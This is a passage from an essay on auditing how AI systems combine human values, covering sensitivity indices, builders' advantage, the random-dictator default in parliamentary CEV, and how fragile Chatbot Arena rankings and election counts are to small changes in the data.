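|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Equal | 0.390 | 0.540 |
| Everyone | Double for allies | 0.436 | 0.573 |
| Remote people dropped | Equal | 0.471 | 0.643 |
| Remote people dropped | Double for allies | 0.525 | 0.675 |

Average support for A runs from 0.39 to 0.675, although nobody's present opinion differs between configurations. That is the uncertainty analysis. The sensitivity analysis then divides the variation among the parameters, using a method that the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed. Let Y be the outcome and Xᵢ one parameter. The first-order sensitivity index is

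Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The auditor fixes the parameter at one setting, averages the outcome over all configurations of the other parameters, and repeats this for every other setting. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. It is also the share of the total variance that fixing the parameter would remove, on average.

The four outcomes with present values average 0.456, and the four with extrapolated values average 0.608. The variance of these two averages is 0.00577, and the variance of all eight outcomes is 0.00844, so extrapolation distance accounts for about 68% of the total variance. The same calculation gives 26% for inclusion and 5% for weighting.

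The remainder, less than 1%, comes from interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on the setting of another. A second measure, the total index, includes them:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the parameters except Xᵢ. Here the auditor fixes everything else, measures how much the outcome still varies as Xᵢ changes, and averages that variance over all the settings of the other parameters. The total index therefore covers the parameter's own effect and its part in every interaction. For distance it is 69%, barely more than the first-order index, because extrapolation raises the outcome by a similar amount whoever is included and however they are weighted.

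These percentages rank the parameters by influence but don't show which setting is right. The extrapolation rule has a share of 68%, so the auditor should look hardest at the builders' reasons for choosing it, though those reasons might turn out to be excellent.

### Choosing the alternatives

The percentages also depend on the alternatives that the auditor allows. Suppose the auditor thinks that builders might give allies five times the weight of other people, and tests that instead of double weight. Weighting's share of the variance rises from 5% to 36%, and distance's share falls from 68% to 42%. Only the range has changed, so a ranking of parameters is no better justified than the ranges used to produce it.

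*Sensitivity Analysis* recommends testing only alternatives that suit the purpose of the index. For example, replacing countries' scores with their ranks handles extreme values well but hides exceptional performance, so it is worth testing only if the index isn't meant to reward such performance. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises federal agencies on estimating costs, is stricter about documentation. Its *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* requires analysts to document the source of every variation, and considers an analysis invalid if it changes inputs by "a subjective plus or minus percentage".

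That standard is hard to meet. *Sensitivity Analysis* gives no reason for moving weights up or down by 25% in its worked example. Lagüera González and colleagues had a principled reason to keep inputs and outputs balanced, but that reason doesn't explain why an input pillar's weight should stop at 10% rather than 5%. An auditor of value aggregation could look for firmer limits in the builders' earlier drafts, the rules of comparable systems, and proposals from the people affected. Where two limits are equally defensible, the auditor can calculate the indices under both and report whether the ranking of the parameters changes.

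The alternatives must also answer the same question. Researchers have debated this requirement at length for multiverse analysis, which runs one research question through many defensible ways of processing and analysing the same data. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defensible methods from equivalent ones. A method is defensible if it could pass peer review on its own. Two methods are equivalent if they can stand in for each other by some stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing. In a test of perception, researchers might report the share of correct answers, or an index of sensitivity that corrects for a person's tendency to say yes. Both are commonly used, but they measure different things.

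Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, treat a common or comparable target as a basic requirement, because otherwise a difference between results may only reflect a difference between questions. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a set of multiverse analyses that found widely varying results. A critic who reanalysed them found that many of the models were no longer justified once the target was clearly fixed, and that those models had produced much of the variation.

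Extrapolation distance raises this difficulty. "How much do people support A?" and "How much would people support A after reflection?" are different questions. An auditor who cares only about the first has to discard the four extrapolated configurations. The outcome then ranges from 0.39 to 0.525, and inclusion accounts for 74% of the variance. An auditor who asks what the system should do on everyone's behalf can keep all eight configurations, because acting on present values and acting on extrapolated values are both serious answers to that question.

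The right set depends on the audit's purpose. Rohrer and colleagues argue that a multiverse meant as criticism may include different questions, provided the researchers could plausibly have asked them. For this reason, an early multiverse analysis took its alternatives from the original researchers' previous publications. An auditor who wants to know how much freedom the builders had should likewise include every question they could have declared, since picking the question was one of their choices. But if the aim is to find out how much support A really has, the auditor should fix the question first. The two audits can give very different results, so they need separate reports.

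Some combinations of acceptable settings are not acceptable. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, an index can't use a geometric average if an earlier step produces negative numbers. In value aggregation, some combinations duplicate each other, as in the plan A example, and an auditor who counts the duplicates separately gives one procedure extra weight. Short and colleagues advise researchers to judge whole combinations, give reasons for each exclusion, and register the final set in advance. But excluding combinations can make the parameters depend on each other, and the variance can be divided cleanly among them only if they vary independently.

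Varying all the choices together still requires judgement about which alternatives are reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, complained that researchers had little guidance or consensus on how to tell whether a choice between alternatives is truly arbitrary. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran this kind of analysis on the same surveys of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The first concluded that any association was small. The second disputed some of the first team's decisions, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Experts will probably disagree even more about which ways of representing humanity are reasonable.

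### A lower bound

No audit can test every assumption, so *Sensitivity Analysis* describes the result as a lower bound on the uncertainty. The eight configurations, for example, all use an average and the same scale of support, and they include only one extrapolation rule.

This is strictly true only of the range of outcomes, which can only widen or stay the same when the auditor adds configurations. The variance can shrink if the new outcomes fall near the middle. The bound also requires every configuration to be defensible, since an absurd one can widen the range without reflecting any real doubt.

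Rohrer and colleagues compare multiverse analysis with the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the sample size. The formula leaves out measurement error, nonresponse, and much else. They call it a lower bound at best, and "sometimes not even that", but it's still a useful baseline. A value-aggregation audit deserves about as much trust. A wide range of outcomes is good evidence that the builders' choices matter, provided the configurations are defensible. If the range is narrow, the audit shows only that the tested choices matter little within the tested limits.

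### Adding a default

Now suppose the procedure must accept or reject A instead of giving it a score, and it departs from the default only when average support for the other side reaches 60% (the earlier example required two thirds). With "not A" as the default, A needs a score of at least 0.6, so it wins in two of the eight configurations, both of which drop the remote people and extrapolate. With "A" as the default, A loses only if its score is 0.4 or lower. It scores 0.39 in one configuration and wins in the other seven.

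Adding the default as a fourth parameter gives 16 configurations, and A wins in nine. To calculate the indices, the auditor can count a win for A as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Parameter | Score: first-order index | Decision: first-order index | Decision: total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 26% | 14% | 38% |
| Weighting | 5% | 2% | 13% |
| Extrapolation distance | 68% | 14% | 38% |
| Default | Not part of the score | 40% | 63% |

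The default, which has no effect on the score, is now the most influential parameter. The influence of distance falls from 68% to 14%, although it moves the score as much as before. An auditor therefore needs to choose carefully which output to study. If the builders publish a support score but act on the yes-or-no decision, an audit of the score alone will miss the parameter that most affects what they do.

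Interactions now account for about 30% of the variance, up from less than 1%. The threshold creates them. Extrapolation raises the score by 0.14 to 0.17 in every configuration, but it changes the decision only when that increase takes the score across a threshold. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every parameter involved.

The auditor can also use the total index to see which parameters are safe to ignore. Weighting is not, because its total index for the decision is 13%, even though its first-order index is only 2%. It changes the result only when everyone is included, the procedure uses present values and the default is A. In that case, A gets 0.39 and loses under equal weights, but gets 0.436 and wins when allies have double weight.

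### Why changing one thing at a time misleads

Suppose the builders declare the configuration that looks most neutral: everyone included, equal weights, present values, and "not A" as the default. The score is 0.39 and A loses. An auditor who doubles the allies' weight gets 0.436. Dropping the remote people instead gives 0.471, and extrapolating gives 0.54. All three scores are below 0.6, so A still loses. A also loses if the default is changed to "A", because average support for "not A" is 0.61, enough to overturn the default.

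A wins in nine of the 16 configurations, even though no single change flips the decision. Four of the six possible pairs of changes make A win, as does any set of three or more. An auditor who varied the parameters only one at a time might therefore report that the decision is robust to all four.

A different starting point gives a different wrong impression. Suppose the builders include everyone, use present values, count allies double and make "A" the default. A wins with a score of 0.436. Changing either the weights or the default flips the decision, but changing either inclusion or distance doesn't. The auditor would conclude that weighting, the least influential parameter overall, is decisive, and that inclusion and distance don't matter.

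Changing one parameter at a time covers a smaller share of the possible configurations as parameters multiply. With four two-way choices, it covers five of the 16 configurations, including the starting point, and with ten it covers 11 of 1,024. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* proved the method's inefficiency geometrically, and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the idea with a cube. If each parameter runs along one side, an analyst who starts at the centre and changes one parameter at a time can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. Every point the analyst visits lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half the cube in three dimensions and a quarter of one per cent of it in ten.

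One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis works properly only when the effects of the parameters add up, as they do in a linear model. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten. Even so, 34% of the papers varied inputs one at a time, while 41% varied them together. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or used an unclear method.

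Saltelli and colleagues attribute the habit of varying one input at a time only partly to ignorance. They note that it makes the cause of any change obvious and keeps modellers close to a starting point they trust. A model is also more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Even if it runs, the range of results can be embarrassingly wide, which the model's owner may not want to hear.

The invented score is almost additive, so changing one parameter at a time would have described it quite well. The decision, however, also depends on interactions between parameters, which that method would miss. Any procedure that acts only above some level of agreement, as coherent extrapolated volition would, has a threshold that can produce such interactions.

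### Builder advantage and outlier rank

The indices describe the procedure without reference to who gains from it. To check whether the declared configuration suits the builders suspiciously well, the auditor needs a measure of how much they like each outcome. Builder advantage is how good an outcome is by the builders' own values. If U is the value they place on an outcome, the advantage of configuration c is

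B(c) = U(F(values; c)).

The outlier rank of the declared configuration, c*, is the share of reasonable configurations that favour the builders at least as much:

R(c*) = (number of configurations with B(c) ≥ B(c*)) / (number of configurations).

A low rank means few alternatives would have served the builders as well. Statisticians test electoral maps similarly, by comparing the official map with many alternatives.

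Suppose the score in the invented population sets the share of a budget that goes to A, and the builders want that share to be as large as possible. If they declare the configuration that scores 0.675, no alternative gives A a larger share, so its rank is one in eight, or 12.5%. The configuration that scores 0.643 has a rank of 25%, and the neutral-looking one that scores 0.39 has a rank of 100%.

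With eight configurations, the lowest possible rank is 12.5%. This is weak evidence that the builders picked their configuration deliberately, because a random draw would give them their favourite one time in eight. Picking the best of eight gives them three bits of influence in Yudkowsky's terms, but an auditor who sees only the result can't tell a deliberate pick from a lucky draw. A rank of 5% requires at least 20 configurations, and a rank of 1% requires at least 100. The 36 versions of coherent extrapolated volition described earlier would allow a rank as low as 2.8%.

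Dividing the range more finely doesn't solve this. Suppose the auditor replaces the two weight settings with 100 evenly spaced ones, from equal to double, which gives 400 configurations. The one that scores 0.675 now has a rank of 0.25%, which looks far more extreme, but the auditor has learned nothing new about the builders. The configuration that scores 0.643 still has a rank of 25%, because 100 of the 400 favour the builders at least as much. New configurations add evidence when they represent separate, defensible designs, and much less when they are slight variations on the old ones. Drawing thousands of random samples from the same eight configurations adds no evidence.

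A low rank is a reason to ask for an explanation, but it is a mistake to read the rank as the probability that the builders were honest. Rohrer and colleagues report that readers make a similar mistake, which some researchers call the "illusion of probability", when they assume that the result most analyses produce is the one most likely to be right. Some analyses may be better than others, and many may share the same flaw. The rank would equal the chance of a result this favourable only if honest builders were equally likely to pick each configuration, but real builders reject some options for good reasons and copy others from earlier systems.

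The rank depends on the choice of alternatives as much as the indices do. Suppose the builders drop the remote people, count allies double and use present values, which gives 0.525. Among all eight configurations, the rank of this result is an unremarkable 62.5%. Among the four that use present values, it favours the builders most, so its rank is 25%, the lowest possible. The builders would prefer the first comparison and their critics the second, so the auditor should decide whether extrapolation belongs in the set before calculating either rank.

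The rank also doesn't measure how much outcomes differ. Moving from 0.643 to 0.675 halves the rank, although A's share of the budget grows by only about three percentage points, so an auditor should also report the difference in builder advantage. The rank is even cruder for a yes-or-no decision. If the builders want A and get it, the rank is nine in 16, or 56%, whichever of the nine configurations they declared, so it is the same whether A wins with a score of 0.675 or with 0.436 because of a favourable default.

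To measure builder advantage, the auditor also needs to know what the builders want. The obvious evidence is what they said and did before anyone saw the results. The auditor should use the builders' present values, since those could have influenced the design. Extrapolating them by the builders' own rule would make the measure depend on a parameter under audit. If the builders disagree among themselves, the auditor can calculate a rank for each faction.

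It is useful to compare how the other groups fare, because a low rank for the builders is less troubling if every group does well under the declared configuration. If each group in the invented population wants a score close to its own present support, the configuration that scores 0.675 is the best of the eight for the allies and the worst for the other two groups.

Lagüera González and colleagues made a comparison of this sort for every economy in the innovation index. They calculated the weights most favorable to each one, with every pillar required to supply between 5% and 20% of its total. The resulting scores correlated at 0.995 with the published ones, so choosing its own weights would have changed little for most economies, although the auditors attribute this partly to the limits they imposed. Malawi and Venezuela did worse with their "best" weights than with the official ones, because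 the limits ruled out the official ones. An auditor who calculates an outlier rank should therefore check that the declared configuration lies within the set of alternatives. If it lies outside, the auditor has already judged it unreasonable and should tell the builders why.

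## Thought experiments on defaults: the random-dictator baseline

The default in the previous section's example openly favoured one option by requiring the other side to get 60% support to win. Other defaults look fair but are more dangerous. The best-documented case is the default in a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It named no option and gave every person the same chance, but it would have given great power to anyone who wanted others to suffer. The underlying idea appeared in 2009, Arbital applied it to CEV in 2016, and Yudkowsky publicly corrected it in 2023. Nobody has run the design, so the only evidence is reasoning about what it would do.

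### A parliament of delegates

The design uses a method that Bostrom (2009) suggested in *Moral uncertainty* for a different problem, which is how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

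Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would win every time. To prevent this, Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord have the delegates believe that the parliament will choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. This false belief gives large parties a reason to make concessions to small ones, and a small party can give way on most issues to win the one it cares about.

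Newberry and Ord (2021) give the fullest account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They distinguish this kind of voting from "random dictator", a lottery in which one voter's preference decides the outcome, because their delegates can first agree on a compromise and vote for that. If the talks fail, each delegate votes for its own favourite, and the two lotteries become the same. Delegates therefore judge every proposed deal against what they would expect if a randomly chosen member decided everything.

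Arbital applied the model to CEV, with people in place of theories, which is the bargaining option described earlier. The aim was to reassure small groups, such as committed defenders of animals, that caring intensely about an issue would give them enough influence that they wouldn't need to seize control of the AI.

### What one per cent can demand

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) points out that the same feature rewards intense cruelty. The argument assumes that everything else works, so each person has a delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated wishes. In its scenario, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment, and the other delegates believe that those votes have some chance of winning.

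The only way to remove that chance is to offer the fanatics something they like better, such as the near-certainty of a lesser punishment. If the heretics fear a small chance of the maximum punishment more than a large chance of the lesser one, most of their delegates will agree to vote for the lesser one. It then has the most votes, and the AI carries it out unless somebody can veto the result. The lesser punishment could still be appalling, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

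The maximum punishment could never have won, because only a few delegates would have voted for it. The majority gives in to a danger that doesn't exist, because the designers led the delegates to believe in it. But telling the delegates the truth would bring back the original problem. Cederborg notes that any majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting the argument. The note imagines that 1% of people would, if chosen, create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If an ordinary dictator gives everyone +1 and a hostile one gives the others −100, an ordinary person can expect

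0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Zero is the value of a worthless future, so ordinary people would accept a deal that left them with nothing and let the hostile 1% use every resource in the universe, as long as nobody suffered. Without the hostile people, ordinary people's baseline would have been +1.

Now suppose that, if talks fail, everyone gets an equal share of the resources and no power to harm others. Ordinary people then control 99% of the resources, so their baseline is about 0.99, and they can refuse any deal worth less than that.

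The danger exists even with moderate numbers. If the hostile outcome is k times as bad as the good one is good, the baseline falls below zero once more than one person in k + 1 is hostile. In a review of Cederborg's post, a reader suggests a case in which five people, one of them a sadist, must choose between cake and spanking. The baseline in this case is negative if a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good.

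Yudkowsky stresses in his note that the hostile people must really want to do harm. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal, so calling their bluff wouldn't defeat them. He considers the argument more than enough reason not to start from random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, perhaps including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Why the usual tests pass

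Random dictator passes the anonymity test because every person has the same chance of being chosen. If a hostile person and an ordinary one swap values, one person in a hundred is still hostile and everyone else's baseline is still −0.01.

Random dictator also passes the neutrality test. Reversing everyone's view exposed the earlier default because option A stood both times. Random dictator has no such fixed outcome. If everyone swapped their opinions of two options, the options' chances of being chosen would swap too.

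The safer default might fail that test, because a ban on harm treats some outcomes differently from others unless it defines harm by what the victims object to. An auditor who preferred whichever default passed more tests could therefore recommend the dangerous one.

### How the baseline shapes the deal

So far, the argument shows which deals people would accept. Predicting the deal they would reach takes a theory of bargaining, and the standard one is John Nash's. In the version used by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the parties choose the option that maximises

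(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here uᵢ is how much party i values the option, dᵢ is what that party gets if talks fail, and pᵢ is the party's weight. Together, the d's form the disagreement point, which rules out any deal that leaves a party worse off than no deal and strengthens parties that have little to lose if talks fail.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example in which bargaining works well. Jane is torn equally between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between them, half goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. This is the disagreement point, and it is worth 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 on both. The product of the two gains is then 3 × 3 = 9, the highest available, so Jane buys the nets.

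Hostile parties change the analysis. Suppose that 1% of the population is hostile and that there are three basic outcomes, with invented values. In the good future, ordinary people get 1 and hostile people get 0. In the second outcome, hostile people use all the resources for purposes that hurt nobody, so ordinary people get 0 and hostile people get 0.5. In the third, hell, ordinary people get −100 and hostile people get 1. The parties can also divide the resources between the first two outcomes in any proportion. Each group's weight is its share of the population.

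With random dictator as the default, the disagreement point is −0.01 for ordinary people and 0.01 for hostile ones. Nash's formula then gives the hostile people about 3% of the resources, which is three times their share of the population but far less than the whole future they could take according to Yudkowsky's note. The results differ because the note describes the worst deal the others would still accept, while the formula divides the gains from agreement between the two sides. Parliamentary CEV does not specify which kind of bargain its delegates would strike.

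If ordinary people value hell at −10,000 instead of −100, the formula gives the hostile people everything. The table shows how well ordinary people do under five defaults.

| Default if talks fail | Nobody hostile | 1% hostile, hell worth −100 | 1% hostile, hell worth −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (0 for everyone) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Equal shares, no power to harm | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
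| Equal shares, harm allowed | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Random dictator | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Each group gets its own worst outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The protection comes from the ban on harm, not from equal shares. If the hostile people may spend their 1% of the resources on hurting others, and each unit of harm counts 100 times as much as a unit of good, the baseline is again 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. Kaczmarek and colleagues use proportional shares as their default and let the parties spend against each other, as in Jane's case. They designed the method for one person's moral uncertainty, but using it to combine different people's wishes would raise the same problem as parliamentary CEV.

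The last default in the table, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the "anti-utopia point", is even worse for ordinary people than random dictator. They list it as a reasonably natural choice, along with random dictator and "doing nothing", and find no uniquely compelling way to choose among them. They point out that there is no fact about what would happen if one person's conflicting theories failed to agree. The same is true of delegates inside an AI, so the designers have to pick a default.

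### Why the model seemed safe

Newberry and Ord saw the parliament as a defence against fanaticism, where an improbable theory dominates decisions by claiming enormous stakes. They argued that a theory "cannot get more sway overall simply by treating more situations as having high stakes". Nash's formula has a similar safeguard. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that multiplying all of one party's values by ten leaves the agreement unchanged.

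Neither safeguard covers this case, because the hostile people gain from wanting something terrible for others, not from exaggerating how much they care. Their own values are the same in the last two columns of the table. Ordinary people's values change only for hell, and multiplying every value by the same number could not produce that change.

Newberry and Ord also praised the incentive to compromise, since even a strong majority would make concessions to keep options it dreaded out of the lottery. The same incentive leads Cederborg's heretics to vote for their own punishment.

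In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already worked out when a theory held with only 1% confidence would determine the choice between two options under Nash's formula. This happens when failure to agree would be far worse than either option according to the dominant theory, but only a little worse according to the improbable one. They were unsure whether real cases meet this condition. They were also writing about moral theories, so a reader would have had to notice that the result applied to people in a CEV.

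Cederborg writes in an Effective Altruism Forum profile (ThomasCederborg) that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade. That is right if the count starts with Bostrom's post, but the application to CEV went unchallenged for about seven years. In either case, having experts read the proposal was not enough to find the problem.

### Would a sweep over defaults have caught it?

An auditor could rerun the bargaining under each of the five defaults, but this can expose the problem only if the test population includes someone hostile. If nobody is hostile, ordinary people get 1 under all five defaults, and the default's sensitivity index is zero. The auditor would conclude that the choice of default hardly matters, which is true for that population.

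If 1% of the population is hostile and hell is worth −100, the auditor would immediately notice the problem with using the anti-utopia point as the default. The problem with random dictator would be easier to miss, because it gives ordinary people 0.97, compared with 0.99 under the safest defaults. That gap becomes obvious only when the possible harm is much greater. The test population therefore has to include hostile people, and the test has to let them cause as much harm as they can.

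A random sample may not contain any hostile people. If 1% of people are hostile, a sample of 100 misses them all 37% of the time, and the auditor needs about 300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. If one person in 10,000 is hostile, a sample of 1,000 misses them about 90% of the time. But a group that small could push everyone else's baseline below zero if the hell it would create were 10,000 times as bad as the good future is good.

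Asking people about their present values might not help either. CEV uses extrapolated wishes, and people who would punish others after reflection may not say so now, or even know it. Many who now say that sinners deserve eternal torment might also drop the idea once they understood what it meant. Nobody knows what fraction of humanity would remain hostile after extrapolation, and we can't learn it from a thought experiment.

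The auditor can get around this by adding invented hostile people to the test population and increasing their number and the harm they could do until the outcome changes. This would show how many hostile people the design can tolerate, though not how likely the bad outcome is. In the example, if hell is worth −10,000, random dictator fails completely when 1% of people are hostile, while ordinary people lose only one hundredth of the good future under the ban on harm. That is a strong reason to prefer the ban, even for someone who thinks the true number of hostile people is probably zero.

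An outlier rank would have given no warning, because builders who are ordinary people do as badly as everyone else under random dictator. In the last column, they do at least as well under all five defaults as under the declared one, so its rank is 100%, the least suspicious rank possible. There is also no sign that anyone chose this default for their own benefit. Arbital took it from a proposal about moral uncertainty, where Bostrom and Ord had added it to protect minorities.

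### Is the default really to blame?

In the original post, Cederborg considers Steve, an ordinary person whose wishes the AI combines with those of billions of others. Many of those people have preferences about what should happen to Steve, and he has no meaningful influence over which of these preferences the AI adopts. Cederborg argued that this is a fault of any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, and by 2025 was presenting it as a problem shared by many proposals. On this view, a different default would remove one way for the AI to harm Steve but leave him just as powerless.

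Cederborg's remedy is a rule that the AI should ignore a preference about Steve unless the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone else. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so the heretics would have no reason to bargain over it. Cederborg describes giving people this influence over which preferences about them the AI counts as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

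Some critics reply that true fanatics are rare, that perhaps nobody would still want eternal torture after reflection, and that designers could exclude anyone who did. Cederborg answers that the parliament would still give the largest advantage to whichever remaining people most wanted to hurt others. Another reply is that future minds may not be able to suffer much more intensely than they can be happy, though this is a guess about minds that don't exist yet. If hell were only as bad as the good future is good, having 1% hostile people would lower everyone else's baseline only to 0.98.

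A third objection is that nobody is likely to build such an AI first, because developers will find it easier to make systems that follow instructions and will prefer their own goals to everyone's. Cederborg replies that a limited system could come first and one that serves a group could come later. Arbital recommends that order for CEV, so even if the objection is right, designers would have more time to find a better default but would still need one.

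The broader claim seems too strong, because in the table, banning harm restores ordinary people to 0.99 while the AI still serves the whole group. Cederborg could reply that an AI with such a ban no longer simply does what the group wants, but that would make the claim true largely by definition. The claim does identify a weakness that a safe bargaining baseline might not fix, since a design could still let a majority vote to mistreat a minority.

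The proposed rule also needs work. Suppose Steve wants to assault his neighbour, and the neighbour wants the AI to restrain him. That preference is about Steve, it may have nothing to do with his well-being, and he is unlikely to approve of it. An AI that followed the rule literally would therefore ignore the neighbour. The designers would have to decide when a preference counts as about someone, and an auditor would have to vary that choice too.

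## Recounts of real votes and ratings

Anyone with the ballots from an election can recount them in a different way, whereas nobody can rerun coherent extrapolated volition with a different default. Researchers keep people's answers fixed, change whom the count includes, how much each answer weighs or which rule combines the answers, and check whether the result changes. These recounts don't test extrapolation distance.

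### Leaving out a handful of votes

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two AI models and vote for the answer they prefer, or declare a tie. AI companies use the resulting ranking of models to judge and design their own. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking.

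The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a score θᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. Trying every possible removal would take far too long, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs and each pair would require a new set of scores. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut that takes less than three minutes on a personal computer:

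1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and choose two models with similar scores, one inside the top group and one just outside it.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, from how the gap would change if that vote counted slightly less.
3. Remove the votes that help the leader most, up to a chosen limit.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

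The last step uses exact scores, so every reversal the method finds is real. But it can miss reversals, so a ranking may be fragile even when the method finds none.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry model weights each result by how surprising it is. If a language model is expected to win 95% of the time, one loss pulls its score down as hard as 19 wins push it up.

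| Ranking | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

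MT-bench's ranking was the most robust, and Huang and colleagues think the likely reasons are its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert judges. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave fewer near-ties at the top. Chatbot Arena's ranking was fragile despite its many votes, even though GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model. The gap between scores matters more than the number of votes. When two models have almost the same score, a few votes can reverse their order, but a user would probably lose little by getting one instead of the other. More is at stake when a procedure acts only on the winner and the top two options are equally popular but very different.

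### Worst-case and random removal

These results describe the worst case, in which someone picks exactly the votes that matter. Losing votes at random is much less likely to change the result. Suppose 10,000 people choose between A and B, and A wins by 5,010 to 4,990. Someone could make B win by removing only 21 of A's supporters, or 0.21% of the voters. If 21 random people drop out instead, B wins only if all of them support A, which has about a one in two million chance. But if a random tenth of the voters drop out, B wins about a quarter of the time.

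A ranking can pass the usual statistical checks and still change when a few chosen votes are removed. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that allows for chance, based on how much each score varies when the votes are resampled at random. Huang and colleagues found rankings of this type in which one model held first place alone until they removed a small, targeted set of votes. They also cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who simulated careless voting by replacing 10% of the votes with random ones and saw two models move by up to five places.

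To check for accidents, such as lost records, an auditor should remove people at random. If the auditor suspects the builders, the audit should use the worst case instead, because builders can choose whom to leave out. But the worst case overstates their power, since they exclude people by a rule they can defend, and few defensible rules would remove exactly the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. A rule that discarded big upsets as probable mistakes would look like ordinary data cleaning and would remove both votes, but it would also remove others that might have the opposite effect. A rule about which people to include would also remove everything an excluded person said, whereas the worst-case method removes single votes. A better test for value aggregation would therefore search plausible exclusion rules and report the one that changes the outcome most.

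People can also leave themselves out of a sample. Darmann and Klamler (2023), in *Does the rule matter?*, surveyed 937 voters as they left nine polling stations in the Austrian city of Graz during a 2019 regional election. Among those who answered, 36% said they had voted for the Greens and 17% for the conservative People's Party. In the official results from the same polling stations, the People's Party won with 24%, and the Greens had 22%. The right-wing Freedom Party received 15% of the official votes, but its voters made up only 6% of the sample because they were less willing to fill in the form or to admit how they had voted.

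Darmann and Klamler corrected for an imbalance in who took part by giving each Freedom Party voter a weight of 2.48 and each Green voter a weight of 0.60, so a Freedom Party voter counted about four times as much as a Green voter. These weights would fail an anonymity test despite their purpose. They also can't correct for any differences between the Freedom Party voters who answered and those who refused. Builders who survey the public about its values will face the same problem, and an auditor should vary their choice of correction too, since it is another form of weighting.

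### Nine rules for one election

The combining rule determines how much a second choice or a strong dislike counts, so it overlaps with weighting, although it isn't one of the four parameters. In the Graz questionnaire, people were asked to rank the six parties, mark the ones they approved of, and grade each party on two scales. From these answers, Darmann and Klamler could work out who would have won under nine rules. The table gives the positions of four of the parties.

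| Rule | Greens | People's Party | NEOS | Freedom Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places (same order with a runoff, or if the weakest party drops out each round) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Fewest last places | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Head-to-head majorities | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Points for each rank (Borda) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Most approvals | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Grades of −1, 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Grades from −20 to 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

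The Greens won under eight of the nine rules. They also beat every other party head to head, with the closest result being 57% to 43% against the People's Party. Most sensible rules will give the same winner when the lead is that large. The People's Party won under the ninth rule, which elects the party with the fewest last places. Two thirds of voters ranked the Freedom Party last. Many of them also disliked the People's Party, but this rule counts only the party each voter ranks last.

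The choice of voting rule affects the lower places much more. NEOS, a small centrist party, was the favourite of few voters, but few disliked it. It came last when only first places counted and second under four of the other rules. The Freedom Party fell from fourth to last when the rule also counted dislike. In head-to-head comparisons, NEOS, the People's Party and the Social Democrats were within three percentage points of one another, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

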